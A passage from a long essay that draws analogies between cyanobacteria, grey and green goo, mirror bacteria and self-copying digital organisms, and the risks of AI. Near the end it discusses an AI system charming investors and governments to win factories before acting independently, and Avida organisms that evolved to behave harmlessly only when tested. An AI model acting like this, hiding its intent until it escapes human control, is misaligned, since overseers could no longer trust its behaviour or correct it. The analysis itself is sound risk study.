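Some of the apparent reversals may not be real. Rivers can erode sulphur from old rocks and deposit it, along with the anomaly, in younger ones. *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* uses this effect to explain why the anomaly came and went at different times in Western Australia than elsewhere. Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, reply that the effect is barely detectable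 worldwide after correcting for uneven sampling, and that the anomaly therefore does reflect the atmosphere of its time.

The sulphur anomaly disappears with so little oxygen in the air that its loss doesn't show whether an animal could have breathed. Heard, Ostrander and colleagues (2025), in *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*, used isotopes of the metal vanadium, which settles out of seawater differently when there is more oxygen. Their South African samples suggest that oxygenated water spread through the world's shallow seas some time after 2.32 billion years ago. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* puts a later peak in atmospheric oxygen at between 1 and 40% of today's level, followed by a collapse before 2.06 billion years ago.

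### How long cyanobacteria had already existed

Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues (2005) argued in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth* that cyanobacteria able to make oxygen evolved only shortly before the worst glaciation. They found no geological features that required oxygen at the time of earlier glaciations, including one 2.9 billion years ago. In their model, cyanobacteria growing in an iron-rich sea could destroy a methane greenhouse in as little as a million years. On this view, there was little delay between the evolution of these cyanobacteria and their effect on the atmosphere.

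Supporters of an earlier date used to cite molecules in rocks 2.7 billion years old that seemed to come from organisms using oxygen, but Kasting and Ji say that later work has discredited this evidence. Kirschvink and Kopp (2008), in *Paleoproterozic Icehouses and the Evolution of Oxygen Mediating Enzymes*, had also questioned whether cells needed oxygen to make some of these molecules.

But other evidence for early oxygen remains. Some organic matter from 2.7 billion years ago contains less carbon-13 than any single known way of taking up carbon can explain. Microbes could have turned dead cells into methane, and bacteria that need oxygen could then have eaten the methane and taken up its carbon. Nitrogen isotopes change in several places at about the same time, and chromium and molybdenum isotopes suggest there was some oxygen 3 billion years ago. Gene comparisons date the common ancestor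 of living cyanobacteria to 3.2 billion years ago, give or take 300 million years.

Horne and colleagues accept that oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have begun 3.5 billion years ago and consider it certain that it existed by 2.5 billion years ago. In their model, an earlier origin produces a longer delay. The very late date for its origin now looks hard to defend, so cyanobacteria probably produced oxygen for at least a couple of hundred million years before much of it stayed in the air.

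### A hundred doublings and 270 million years

That is a strange delay for something that multiplies as fast as a bacterium. Suppose that one cell contains 10^-13 grams of carbon. All life today contains about 550 billion tonnes, or 5.5 × 10^17 grams. The number of doublings between the two is

log2(5.5 × 10^17 / 10^-13) = log2(5.5 × 10^30) ≈ 102

At one doubling a day, the descendants of a single cell would match the carbon in every living thing in less than four months.

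Cells cannot keep this up because they run out of light and nutrients. Sunlight reaches only the top of the sea, and cells near the surface shade the ones below. Plankton contain roughly one atom of phosphorus for every 106 of carbon, so 550 billion tonnes of carbon in plankton would need about 13 billion tonnes of phosphorus. New phosphorus comes from rock, which weathers slowly.

Even a sea full of cyanobacteria would have changed the air only slowly. The air now holds about 3.7 × 10^19 moles of oxygen. The two middle rows below combine this amount with Kasting and Ji's figures for modern photosynthesis and burial. The last row assumes that widespread oxygen production began 2.7 billion years ago and that the air first changed 2.43 billion years ago.

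| What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|
| One cell's descendants match the carbon in all life, doubling daily | 102 days |
| Photosynthesis makes as much oxygen as the air now holds, if nothing decays | About 4,000 years |
| Burial leaves over the same amount, if nothing else absorbs it | About 2 million years |
| The actual air begins to change | About 270 million years |

A strain that divided twice as fast would save 51 days in the first row and make almost no difference to the others. Once the cells had filled the available water, how fast oxygen built up depended on how much carbon the mud buried and how much iron and gas there was to react with the oxygen. An estimate of how fast a self-replicator could change the world can be wrong by a factor of about a billion if it is based only on doubling time.

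In *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode*, Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026) describe how nutrients controlled the pace of oxygenation. They measured different chemical forms of phosphorus in a South African drill core that covers the aftermath of a great glaciation. In their reconstruction, melting ice and rapid weathering washed phosphorus into the sea, cyanobacteria flourished, mud buried more carbon, and oxygen rose.

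The oxygen then reacted with pyrite on land, and rivers carried the resulting sulphate to the sea. Bacteria used the sulphate and gave off hydrogen sulphide, which broke up iron minerals on the seabed and released the phosphorus they had trapped. The extra phosphorus fed more growth. Eventually the sulphate ran low, iron trapped the phosphorus again, and oxygen production fell. Alcott and colleagues think cycles like this made the rise in oxygen unstable from about 2.43 to 2.06 billion years ago.

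### Whether the oxygen froze the planet

The Sun was dimmer then, so the Earth needed a stronger greenhouse effect to stay warm, and methane may have supplied part of it. Kasting and Ji's group has estimated that the atmosphere held 100 to 1,000 parts per million of methane before the rise of oxygen, enough to warm the planet by 6 to 12°C. Today it holds about 1.8 parts per million. Oxygen destroys methane. If it did so quickly enough, the planet would have cooled and ice would have spread, cooling the planet further by reflecting sunlight. In a "snowball Earth", ice reaches the tropics or covers the whole planet.

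Kopp and colleagues called this a climate disaster triggered by the evolution of photosynthesis. Warke and colleagues later confirmed the order of events that this account requires. In their Russian cores, the glacial deposits lie 60 metres above rocks that already lack the sulphur anomaly. This rules out the idea that a snowball Earth led to oxygen-producing photosynthesis. The cores don't show that the oxygen caused the ice, or how much time separated the two. The university's press release, *Snowball's chance in Earth and early signs of life* (2020), calls the loss of methane "one possible mechanism".

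Kasting and Ji add that oxygen rose a second time between 800 and 600 million years ago, and that snowball glaciations accompanied that rise too. This strengthens the case that rising oxygen caused glaciations by removing methane, but there may have been little methane to remove. In some models they review, only about 1 part per million was left by the time oxygen rose. Kasting and Ji object that these models leave out important methane sources or assume too little life in the sea.

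Geologists have other explanations for the ice. *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents* uses climate simulations to study how the position of mountains affects whether the Earth freezes over. *Timing and tempo of the Great Oxidation Event* (2017) attributes both the start and the end of the glaciations partly to vast volcanic eruptions. In Harada and colleagues' model, the thaw after a snowball in turn causes a large rise in oxygen over the following one to ten million years.

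Oxygen from cyanobacteria probably contributed to at least one severe glaciation, but the evidence does not show that their growth alone caused it.

### Whether the oxygen caused a mass extinction

In *The Virus*, the novelist Hugh Howey repeats the common claim that anaerobic life (organisms that live without oxygen) "was utterly destroyed" and that most life at the time went extinct. Some authors call the event the Oxygen Holocaust.

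Oxygen probably killed many microbes. It forms reactive molecules that damage cells, and it disables some enzymes, including nitrogenase, which microbes use to take nitrogen from the air. Cyanobacteria themselves have to protect their nitrogenase from the oxygen they make.

But nobody knows how many species the oxygen killed off. Palaeontologists recognise later mass extinctions because the shells and bones of known species disappear from the rocks. Microbes from 2.4 billion years ago left few fossils, and two species with entirely different chemistry can look like the same tiny sphere. Either a mass extinction or a slow retreat in which few lineages died out could have happened without leaving a trace.

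Geological evidence about the oxygen makes a slow retreat seem at least as likely. Oxygen first rose to around a millionth of today's level, and that rise may have reversed several times. Long before then, oxygen oases had exposed some microbes to much higher concentrations. Most importantly, anaerobes could retreat to the deep sea, most of which remained without oxygen for more than a billion years. Methanogens still live in swamps, seabed mud and the guts of cattle.

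There is better evidence for a collapse in productivity, the rate at which living things make organic matter. In *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation* (2019), Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues studied sulphate minerals about 2 billion years old from the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay, Canada. Such minerals take in a little oxygen from the air, and its isotopes roughly indicate how much photosynthesis was happening at the time. The team inferred that productivity fell by more than 80%, though the exact figure depends on assumptions about how much carbon dioxide and oxygen the air contained.

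This collapse does not confirm the mass extinction, because it came at the end of the Great Oxidation Event, about 400 million years after oxygen first built up in the air. Hodgskiss and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of nutrients such as phosphorus, not to oxygen poisoning. Productivity also measures how much life is growing, not how many species there are.

### Land plants

Life changed the climate again when plants spread over the land, beginning about 470 million years ago. Forests followed in the Devonian period, which ended about 360 million years ago. Roots split rock and released acids that dissolved it, which sped up the weathering reactions that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Plants also made wood, which decays slowly. Swamps buried large amounts of it, and some of the buried wood became coal. This burial left more oxygen in the air, as the burial of plankton had.

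Carbon dioxide fell, oxygen rose, and a long ice age followed. Researchers still disagree about how much carbon dioxide the forests removed and how much of the cooling came from moving continents. Some also suspect that phosphorus washed off the newly rooted land and fed plankton blooms, whose decay used up the oxygen in parts of the sea and contributed to extinctions there. Again, the plants just grew where they could, and the changes took tens of millions of years. This second case makes it harder to dismiss cyanobacteria as a one-off, though both cases involve photosynthetic organisms.

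### What a by-product can show about AI

Cyanobacteria show that a self-replicator can transform a planet without aiming to. They also add something to the example of smallpox. A virus needs its hosts, which sometimes limits the damage it does. Cyanobacteria gained nothing from the anaerobes they displaced at the surface, so they had no evolutionary reason to leave them a habitable world. Boudry's point that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts is therefore no reassurance for species that a replicator doesn't depend on.

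Selection could not have corrected the problem either. A cell that made less oxygen would have grown more slowly and still been exposed to its neighbours' oxygen. Each cell benefited from its own growth, while the harm from its oxygen was shared by everything around it. Economists describe pollution from competing factories in the same way, and this part of the comparison could also hold for AI systems if they compete and the harm from each is spread widely.

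To have effects on this scale, AI systems would have to run a lot of physical industry, which could take up land and electricity that people need. The heat from its machines would also limit such an industry. Sceptics doubt that AI systems will ever run that much industry, and cyanobacteria provide no evidence either way.

Howey expects code that adapts and copies itself to overrun today's computer networks, forcing people to build new ones, and he calls a digital version of the Great Oxidation Event inevitable. He is right that no evil intention is necessary, but the original event doesn't show that a digital one is inevitable. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis seems to have evolved only once, and countless other microbial innovations didn't change the atmosphere. Our planet's history is also a biased sample, because animals like us need oxygen and would find such an event in their past however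 unlikely it was.

The atmosphere changed slowly because of the Earth's chemistry, which is little reassurance about AI. AI systems would face different obstacles, such as shortages of chips and power stations, which people are working hard to overcome. Human industry is a better guide to how fast an economy can alter a planet by accident. It has raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about half in less than three centuries.

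Industry is also the better comparison because people can see what they are doing. They noticed that certain refrigerant gases were destroying the ozone layer and agreed in 1987 to phase them out. They have understood the effects of carbon dioxide for decades and have done much less about it. Foresight makes it possible to stop a harmful by-product, but someone still has to care enough to pay for it. An AI system capable of running an industry would presumably know what that industry was doing to people. If it continued, it would be acting out of indifference rather than ignorance, unlike cyanobacteria, so an argument that it would continue has to be based on what it wants.

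The oxygen did a great deal of good, but nearly all the organisms that benefited came later. It lets our cells, through their mitochondria, get more than ten times as much energy from sugar as fermentation can, and the ozone that forms from it protects life on land from ultraviolet light. Even if AI leads to a flourishing civilisation of machines, people living now could still lose by it, as the anaerobes in the surface waters did when oxygen spread.

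They did survive, however. The biologist Eliot Bush (2023) draws some hope from similar cases in an essay for Scientific American, *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*. Bacteria and other single-celled life persisted after plants and animals evolved, and some microbes found new homes inside animals. Humans might likewise keep a niche. Machines do not need oxygen or food, so perhaps they could mine the outer planets and leave us the Earth.

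The anaerobes are arguably a closer match for Bush's hope, since a change made by newcomers drove them out of places where they had lived. But they kept a niche in deep water and mud because oxygen could not get in. It is hard to think of an equivalent refuge for people, since machines work well in most of the places where humans live. A microbial lineage can also survive in a few centimetres of mud, while people who ask whether humanity will be all right have much more than bare survival in mind.

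Bush's own account of competition is less hopeful. He imagines two countries run by AI in which humans no longer do useful work. One devotes itself to pleasing its people. The other spends less on them and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may take over the first. AIs that left the whole Earth to humans would be giving up a lot of resources to please them, which would put those AIs at the same disadvantage unless space offered them something better or an agreement restrained their competitors. Bush wants people to keep an economic role and start making rules now, rather than rely on the machines' generosity. He argues that the early stages of a major change in life's history have often determined what came after.

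## Algae, bacteria and grey goo: whether microscopic factories could cover a planet

Cyanobacteria took hundreds of millions of years to change the atmosphere. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that engineered replicators might ruin the living world in days. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Artificial "bacteria" able to digest almost anything could spread like pollen on the wind and turn living things to dust. People came to call this danger "grey goo".

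Drexler was thinking of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, often out of diamond-like materials. The word now covers almost any work with very small structures. Grey goo comes up in arguments about AI because a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, might be able to design machines of the kind Drexler described. If it had these microscopic factories, it might no longer need human ones.

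### Drexler's retreat

Drexler and Chris Phoenix's 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" argued that nanotechnology doesn't need tiny machines that copy themselves. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes the alternative as a desktop factory containing microscopic tools that make small parts and join them into larger ones. A tool taken out of the factory would do nothing, and the factory could not move around, live off natural materials or mutate.

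Such factories could still multiply very quickly. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) wrote up, Phoenix said that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month. But somebody would have to keep supplying them with the right materials.

*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) quotes Drexler as saying that runaway replicators are "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". But in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" because nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering it would take. He worried more about how people would choose to use nanotechnology, especially when competing with each other.

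Grey goo had also become an embarrassment to the field. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented a public argument between Drexler and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley. *Wired article on Drexler*, a mailing-list post, quotes Smalley as writing, "You and people around you have scared our children." According to the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil worried that the move away from self-replicating machines was largely political, and thought people would still need them as a defence against malicious ones.

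Drexler seems right that a manufacturer would have no reason to build grey goo. But his argument doesn't cover someone who wants to cause destruction, or an AI system trying to become independent of human factories. Such an AI would have a good reason to want machines that get their energy and materials from the natural environment.

### Algae as an existence proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, take their evidence from living cells. Their argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes roughly like this:

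1. Algae are microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves, and their numbers can double in less than a day.
2. Algae contain ribosomes, which can make a huge variety of proteins, and proteins can in turn make other materials, such as bone.
3. Natural selection has left many good designs untried, because it works by small changes to existing organisms and each change has to be useful on its own.
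4. A superintelligence would not be limited in this way, and would be a much better engineer than any human.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence could probably build microscopic factories that copy themselves, including ones better than algae.

The first two premises are true, and they show that physics allows a tiny solar-powered factory that copies itself. Whether anything better than algae is possible depends on the other two.

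Yudkowsky and Soares give good examples of evolution's failures. In giraffes, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a distance of about fifteen feet. The route made sense in fish, which have no necks, and evolution has never been able to reroute it. They also point out that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. They think evolution uses weak materials partly because random changes to them are more likely to produce something useful.

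Human engineers have outdone nature in strength, speed and much else, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to go further. They compare algae to birds, which showed inventors that flight was possible. But engineers' record of outdoing nature doesn't include self-replication, the ability that matters here. Aeroplanes can't reproduce, and nobody has yet built a machine that makes copies of itself out of air, soil and sunlight. This isn't strong evidence that it can't be done, because engineers with factories have had little reason to try.

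Another of their examples shows that we can know physics allows something long before we know how hard it will be to build. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman used DNA and simple arithmetic to argue, correctly, that computers could store vastly more information in much less space. In the same lecture, he passed on a friend's idea for a tiny mechanical surgeon that a patient could swallow, which nobody has built.

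### How fast the goo could spread

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) made the first serious attempt to calculate how quickly grey goo could consume the living world, a process he called global ecophagy. He started with a replicator of about 70 million atoms with a mass of 1.7 × 10^-18 kg. Its two arms each place about a million molecules per second, and it builds a copy of itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

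He puts the mass of all living things at 5 × 10^15 kg, of which 23% is carbon, so there is enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines. If nothing slows the growth, and each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the mass of machines after a time t is

M(t) = M0 × e^(t/τ)

where M0 is the mass of the first machine and τ is the replication time. The time needed to use up all the carbon is then

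t = τ × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 100 × 76 = 7,600 seconds

or just over two hours. This is no more of a forecast than the hundred doublings that would take one cyanobacterium to the mass of all life.

Machines carried by the wind from a single place would need about a month to reach the whole planet, though someone could release them in many places at once. Chemical shortages could also slow them down, because some designs need so much sulphur that copying might take 40 times as long.

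Freitas emphasizes heat more than any other limit. He assumes that building a kilogram of machinery gives off 100 megajoules of heat, an estimate from Drexler. A kilogram of machines that builds another kilogram every 100 seconds therefore gives off a million watts. If too many machines work at once, they boil or burn the plants they are feeding on.

Freitas calculates how long the goo would take if it limited itself to warming the planet by about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection. He ignores the greenhouse effect and treats the Earth as a nearly perfect radiator. It absorbs 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts, where T is the surface temperature in kelvins. These balance at about 281 K. At 285 K, the Earth can get rid of an extra

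2.8 × 10^7 × 285^4 − 1.75 × 10^17 ≈ 10^16 watts

This is about 500 times as much power as humanity now uses. At 100 MJ/kg, converting 5 × 10^15 kg gives off 5 × 10^23 joules, so the time required is

5 × 10^23 / 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 20 months. Freitas repeats the calculation for other temperatures and for much more efficient machines:

| Surface temperature | Time at 100 MJ/kg | Time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
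|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

His estimate of 20 months looks too long. He applies the 100 MJ needed to make each kilogram of machinery to the entire mass of living things, but only the carbon would end up in machines. If we count only the 1.2 × 10^15 kg of carbon, the time falls to about four and a half months. The shorter time also fits the available fuel better, since burning everything alive would release only about 10^23 joules.

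The right-hand column shows how much depends on efficiency. Freitas says no known design comes close to 0.1 MJ/kg and doubts that early machines would be much more efficient than enzymes. Plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

If he is right about efficiency, goo that copies itself quickly would be detectable early. To avoid heating the Earth above 300 K, machines with a replication time of 100 seconds would have to slow down when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

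Seven months' warning is useful only if there is a way to fight back, and Freitas relies on people having already built defensive robots about as advanced as the goo. He also considers machines that float in the air, run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. These would block out the sun before they gave off much heat, with only three and a half hours between 1% dimming and complete darkness. To stop them, he proposes launching 88 kg of robots carrying very fine nets from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. Better dust detectors could give earlier warning, but the nets would still need to be ready.

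### Why chemists doubt diamond machines

Freitas assumed that someone could build the machines. A chemist who writes as bhauth disputed this in the LessWrong post "Grey goo is unlikely", raising objections about materials, water, heat and assembly.

Many materials that make large machines strong are poor choices for tiny ones. Most metals corrode, and a layer of rust that hardly matters on a bridge would go through a part a few atoms thick. Diamond doesn't rust, but making it from plants means stripping oxygen and hydrogen from the carbon, which takes a lot of energy.

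Water would interfere with building diamond because a half-built piece has exposed atoms that react with almost anything they touch. The machine would therefore need to keep its workspace dry while taking in food that is mostly water. Living cells avoid this problem by doing their chemistry in water, with molecules that tolerate it.

A machine that works faster gets hotter, and heat makes its small parts shake, which causes more mistakes. Freitas quotes Drexler's calculation that a tiny force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 K, 3% at 500 K and 16% at 1,000 K.

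Assembly may be the hardest part. Smalley told Drexler that chemistry this precise "cannot be done simply by mushing two molecular objects together". A machine with 70 million atoms would also have to copy itself very accurately. If it placed atoms one at a time and got one in a million wrong, each copy would contain about 70 errors, and copies of those copies would contain more.

The LessWrong post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* replies that there are so many possible designs that only a very robust proof could rule them all out, and it calls for a broad consensus among physicists before giving up on Drexler. This is an odd burden of proof, since physicists rarely try to prove that things nobody can build are impossible. One commenter says that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked for years on building with diamond, and that the project "eventually petered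 out" because diamond surfaces were so unpleasant to work with. The commenter was also glad that Yudkowsky's book had stopped treating exotic nanotechnology as a main threat.

None of these objections applies to bacteria, which are tiny, wet, warm and full of errors but still copy themselves. The chemists must therefore be arguing that a microscopic replicator has to be a lot like a cell, not that it is impossible. If so, it may have many of a cell's limitations.

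### Green goo

*Green goo is plausible*, a reply to bhauth, accepts cells as the starting point and argues that an AI system could engineer organisms that take over the living world without any new physics. Natural organisms already grow fast. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, and algae can double in about a day and a half. A maize plant turns a quarter-gram seed into a quarter-kilogram cob in about 80 days, a thousandfold increase equal to about ten doublings of eight days each.

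The post describes a hypothetical plant that spreads as a mat, builds itself from ready-made parts and digests the trees in its way. It could share food with engineered insects that attack its competitors, and receive genetic updates when a natural enemy found a way to eat it. The author thinks the mat's edge could easily advance by 100 metres a day.

The post gives no calculation for that speed, and sunlight would limit it. Freitas calculated how fast replicators could grow if they covered all the land on Earth and turned 30% of the light into useful energy, far more than crops convert. If building each kilogram took 100 MJ, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of everything now alive. That would be very fast by the standards of the last section, but it is much longer than days. A plant that also digested forests might spread faster, because it would have more energy at first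 and could be much thinner than a forest.

The post makes a convincing case that green goo breaks no physical law, but a weaker case that anyone could design it, since it requires plants with transport networks, simple biological computers and moving mouths. A later reviewer said that the AI would practically have to build a scientific discipline from scratch.

### Why no organism has covered the Earth

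No organism has taken over the planet in more than three billion years, which is odd if the right one could. Bacteria live almost everywhere, and Freitas cites an estimate of 5 × 10^30 of them, but they belong to a huge number of species. *Green goo is plausible* attributes the lack of a takeover to evolution being "slow and dumb", and ecology provides some other explanations.

A lack of iron limits the growth of plankton in parts of the open ocean, and an engineered cell would need iron or a substitute too. According to Freitas's figures, living things store less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. This suggests that a more efficient leaf is possible, and solar panels do capture far more. But many places have few plants because the climate is too dry or too cold, and a more efficient leaf wouldn't help there unless it also needed less water or warmth.

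A very common species is also a large supply of food for anything that can eat it, and viruses spread easily through a dense population. A cell has limited energy, so one that puts more into growth has less left for defence, and one that could digest anything would have to use some of its energy to make enzymes for every food. The fastest-growing bacteria live on a limited range of foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

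About 49 million years ago, when the surface of the Arctic Ocean was often fresh, a small floating fern called *Azolla* spread across it and bloomed on and off for around a million years. The fern buried enough carbon to help cool the planet. But it can't tolerate salty water, so it never covered the other oceans.

The best evidence on the other side comes from invasive species. Australia had its own grazing animals, but imported rabbits still overran much of it. The plants and animals already living in a place are clearly not the best possible ones for it. *Green goo is plausible* gives the example of kudzu, an Asian vine that smothers trees in the American South. (Kudzu is a good example of the limits too, because it grows best along sunny edges and covers only a small part of the region's forests.)

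Evolution is faster in organisms that reproduce quickly. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 2 × ln(N)/0.03 generations to spread through a population of N. For a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares give. This would take nearly 20,000 years in humans but 11 days in bacteria dividing every 20 minutes, so microbes have had plenty of time to evolve small improvements.

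Evolution is much worse at changes that need several new parts at once. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine five genes that are useful only in combination, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one individual in 100,000 has all five, and its offspring usually lose the combination when sexual reproduction shuffles the genes again. Bacteria divide without this shuffling, but they still have to acquire all five genes.

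An engineered microbe that just grew a little faster than its natural relatives would therefore be unlikely to take over. Similar microbes have probably already evolved, and strains that people have improved for industry often do badly in the wild. An engineered change that evolution couldn't produce in small steps would be more worrying, particularly if it protected the microbe from its enemies.

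### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists think that building a bacterium from mirror-image molecules would be such a change. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these reversed.

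The danger arises because living things recognise molecules by their shape. Parts of the immune system might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that the bacterium would also have a disadvantage, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it, just as humans can taste left-handed glucose but can't live on it.

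In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might spread out of control and cause severe infections, and supported the warning with a 299-page technical report. The group had 38 members, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Several had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks. The group thought the ability to create such organisms was at least a decade away.

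By 2025, "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea, according to the synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted in Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. In 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarised a prevention plan from the research organisation RAND. According to the plan, governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible, and they should cooperate with China and other scientific powers. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), also published by RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

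*Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), an article on the news site kz24.news, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned about the problem in 2026, and that experts met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it. It adds that *The Economist* has called for controls on orders of unusual biochemical ingredients and for limits on AI systems that could help with the work. The article also reports some uncertainty about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, since British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immune systems but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells.

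Mirror life is a useful precedent for people who worry about AI, because scientists have taken it seriously before anyone has built it. They asked which mechanisms keep ordinary bacteria in check and whether each would still work against mirror bacteria, rather than arguing from a likeness to smallpox.

The politics of AI are harder than those of mirror bacteria. Researchers can give up mirror bacteria and still use individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. No company earns money from mirror bacteria, while AI companies have customers and investors who want more capable systems. Even so, Ireland says preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect.

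### Replacing human industry

An AI system needs electricity and chips, so an organism that overran the planet could be a catastrophe for people and still be useless to the AI. The last part of the argument for green goo is therefore that biology could also replace human industry. *Green goo is plausible* suggests that the AI could run generators on the sap of engineered plants and salvage chips from abandoned buildings until it can restart a chip factory.

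*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes an engineered species that builds power stations and chip factories by instinct, much as termites build mounds. The power stations could certainly burn sap, but chips are much harder to make. The paper's author notes that a gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, which is plenty of room for the blueprints. The bottleneck is carrying them out. In von Neumann's terms, the DNA would hold the description, but the AI would still need a builder that could follow it. Humans have all the relevant designs on file, yet only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

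The author argues that even if biology can't produce grey goo, ordinary robot factories that make more robot factories would have much the same effect, only more slowly. The author cites an estimate that such factories could double in number about every five weeks, which would multiply them more than a thousandfold in a year.

One commenter doubts this, citing machine shops. A machine shop can make most of the parts for another one, but in practice shops buy most of what they need from the wider economy because that is much quicker. The commenter guesses that a shop working alone would need about five years to reproduce everything in it, except what it can't realistically make, such as electronics. So the first robot factories would probably depend on human suppliers for some time, and the five-week estimate applies only once they no longer do.

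Another commenter thinks the slow route would give people two or three chances to fix a misaligned AI system, because the system would have to build mines, factories and ships in plain view. But the same commenter expects such a system to charm investors and governments into wanting the factories, so people could learn little from its good behaviour in the meantime about what it would do once the factories could run without human help.

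## Digital organisms: what happened when programs were left to copy themselves

People have been writing programs that copy themselves for decades. Artificial life researchers release such programs into simulated computers, where the programs compete for memory and processing time, and watch what evolves. The researchers can record every copy and every error, which nobody can do for cyanobacteria. These replicators are also software, like AI systems, so comparing the two avoids the obvious physical differences between microbes and AI.

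### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, one of the first of these simulated worlds, in 1990. He wrote its first organism, a program of 80 instructions that contained only the code for copying itself (Ray, 1995), and he gave neither it nor its descendants a goal. Tierra introduced random errors into the copying, and it deleted the oldest programs and the ones that caused the most errors.

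*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers in the field, reports that complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened.

Shorter programs take less time to copy, so selection favoured them. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

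Some programs became shorter by losing their copying code. A program in Tierra found the next piece of code to run by searching for a matching pattern of instructions, and the match could lie inside a neighbouring program. A program with no copying code could therefore copy itself by running a neighbour's copying code, much as a virus uses a cell's ribosomes. Ray called these programs parasites.

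Programs whose patterns no longer matched the parasites' were immune until parasites evolved new patterns. Then hyperparasites appeared. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to make more hyperparasites. Later, Ray found programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats that invaded those groups.

Tierra showed that exploitation can evolve in software without anyone planning it. It took only copying, errors and a shortage of memory. But Ray had designed the programming language so that programs would often still work after a random change, whereas a random change usually breaks ordinary software. The organisms could also run only on Tierra's simulated machine, so they could not spread to real machines.

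### The Avida organisms that played dead

Avida, a later system, works in a similar way but gives programs more processing time if they perform certain calculations, so those programs reproduce faster.

The biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest calculation was to check whether two numbers were equal, and about half of their populations evolved a way to do it, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, a mutation on the way to the solution had halved the program's fitness. Lineages in Avida could therefore sometimes get past a harmful step, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about nanotechnology assumes that each evolutionary change has to be useful on its own. Their assumption is still a good rule of thumb.

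The best-known story about Avida, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, is about an experiment by Charles Ofria. He wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, which required stopping them from evolving to reproduce faster. He had Avida pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it.

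Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually found that his test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly outside it.

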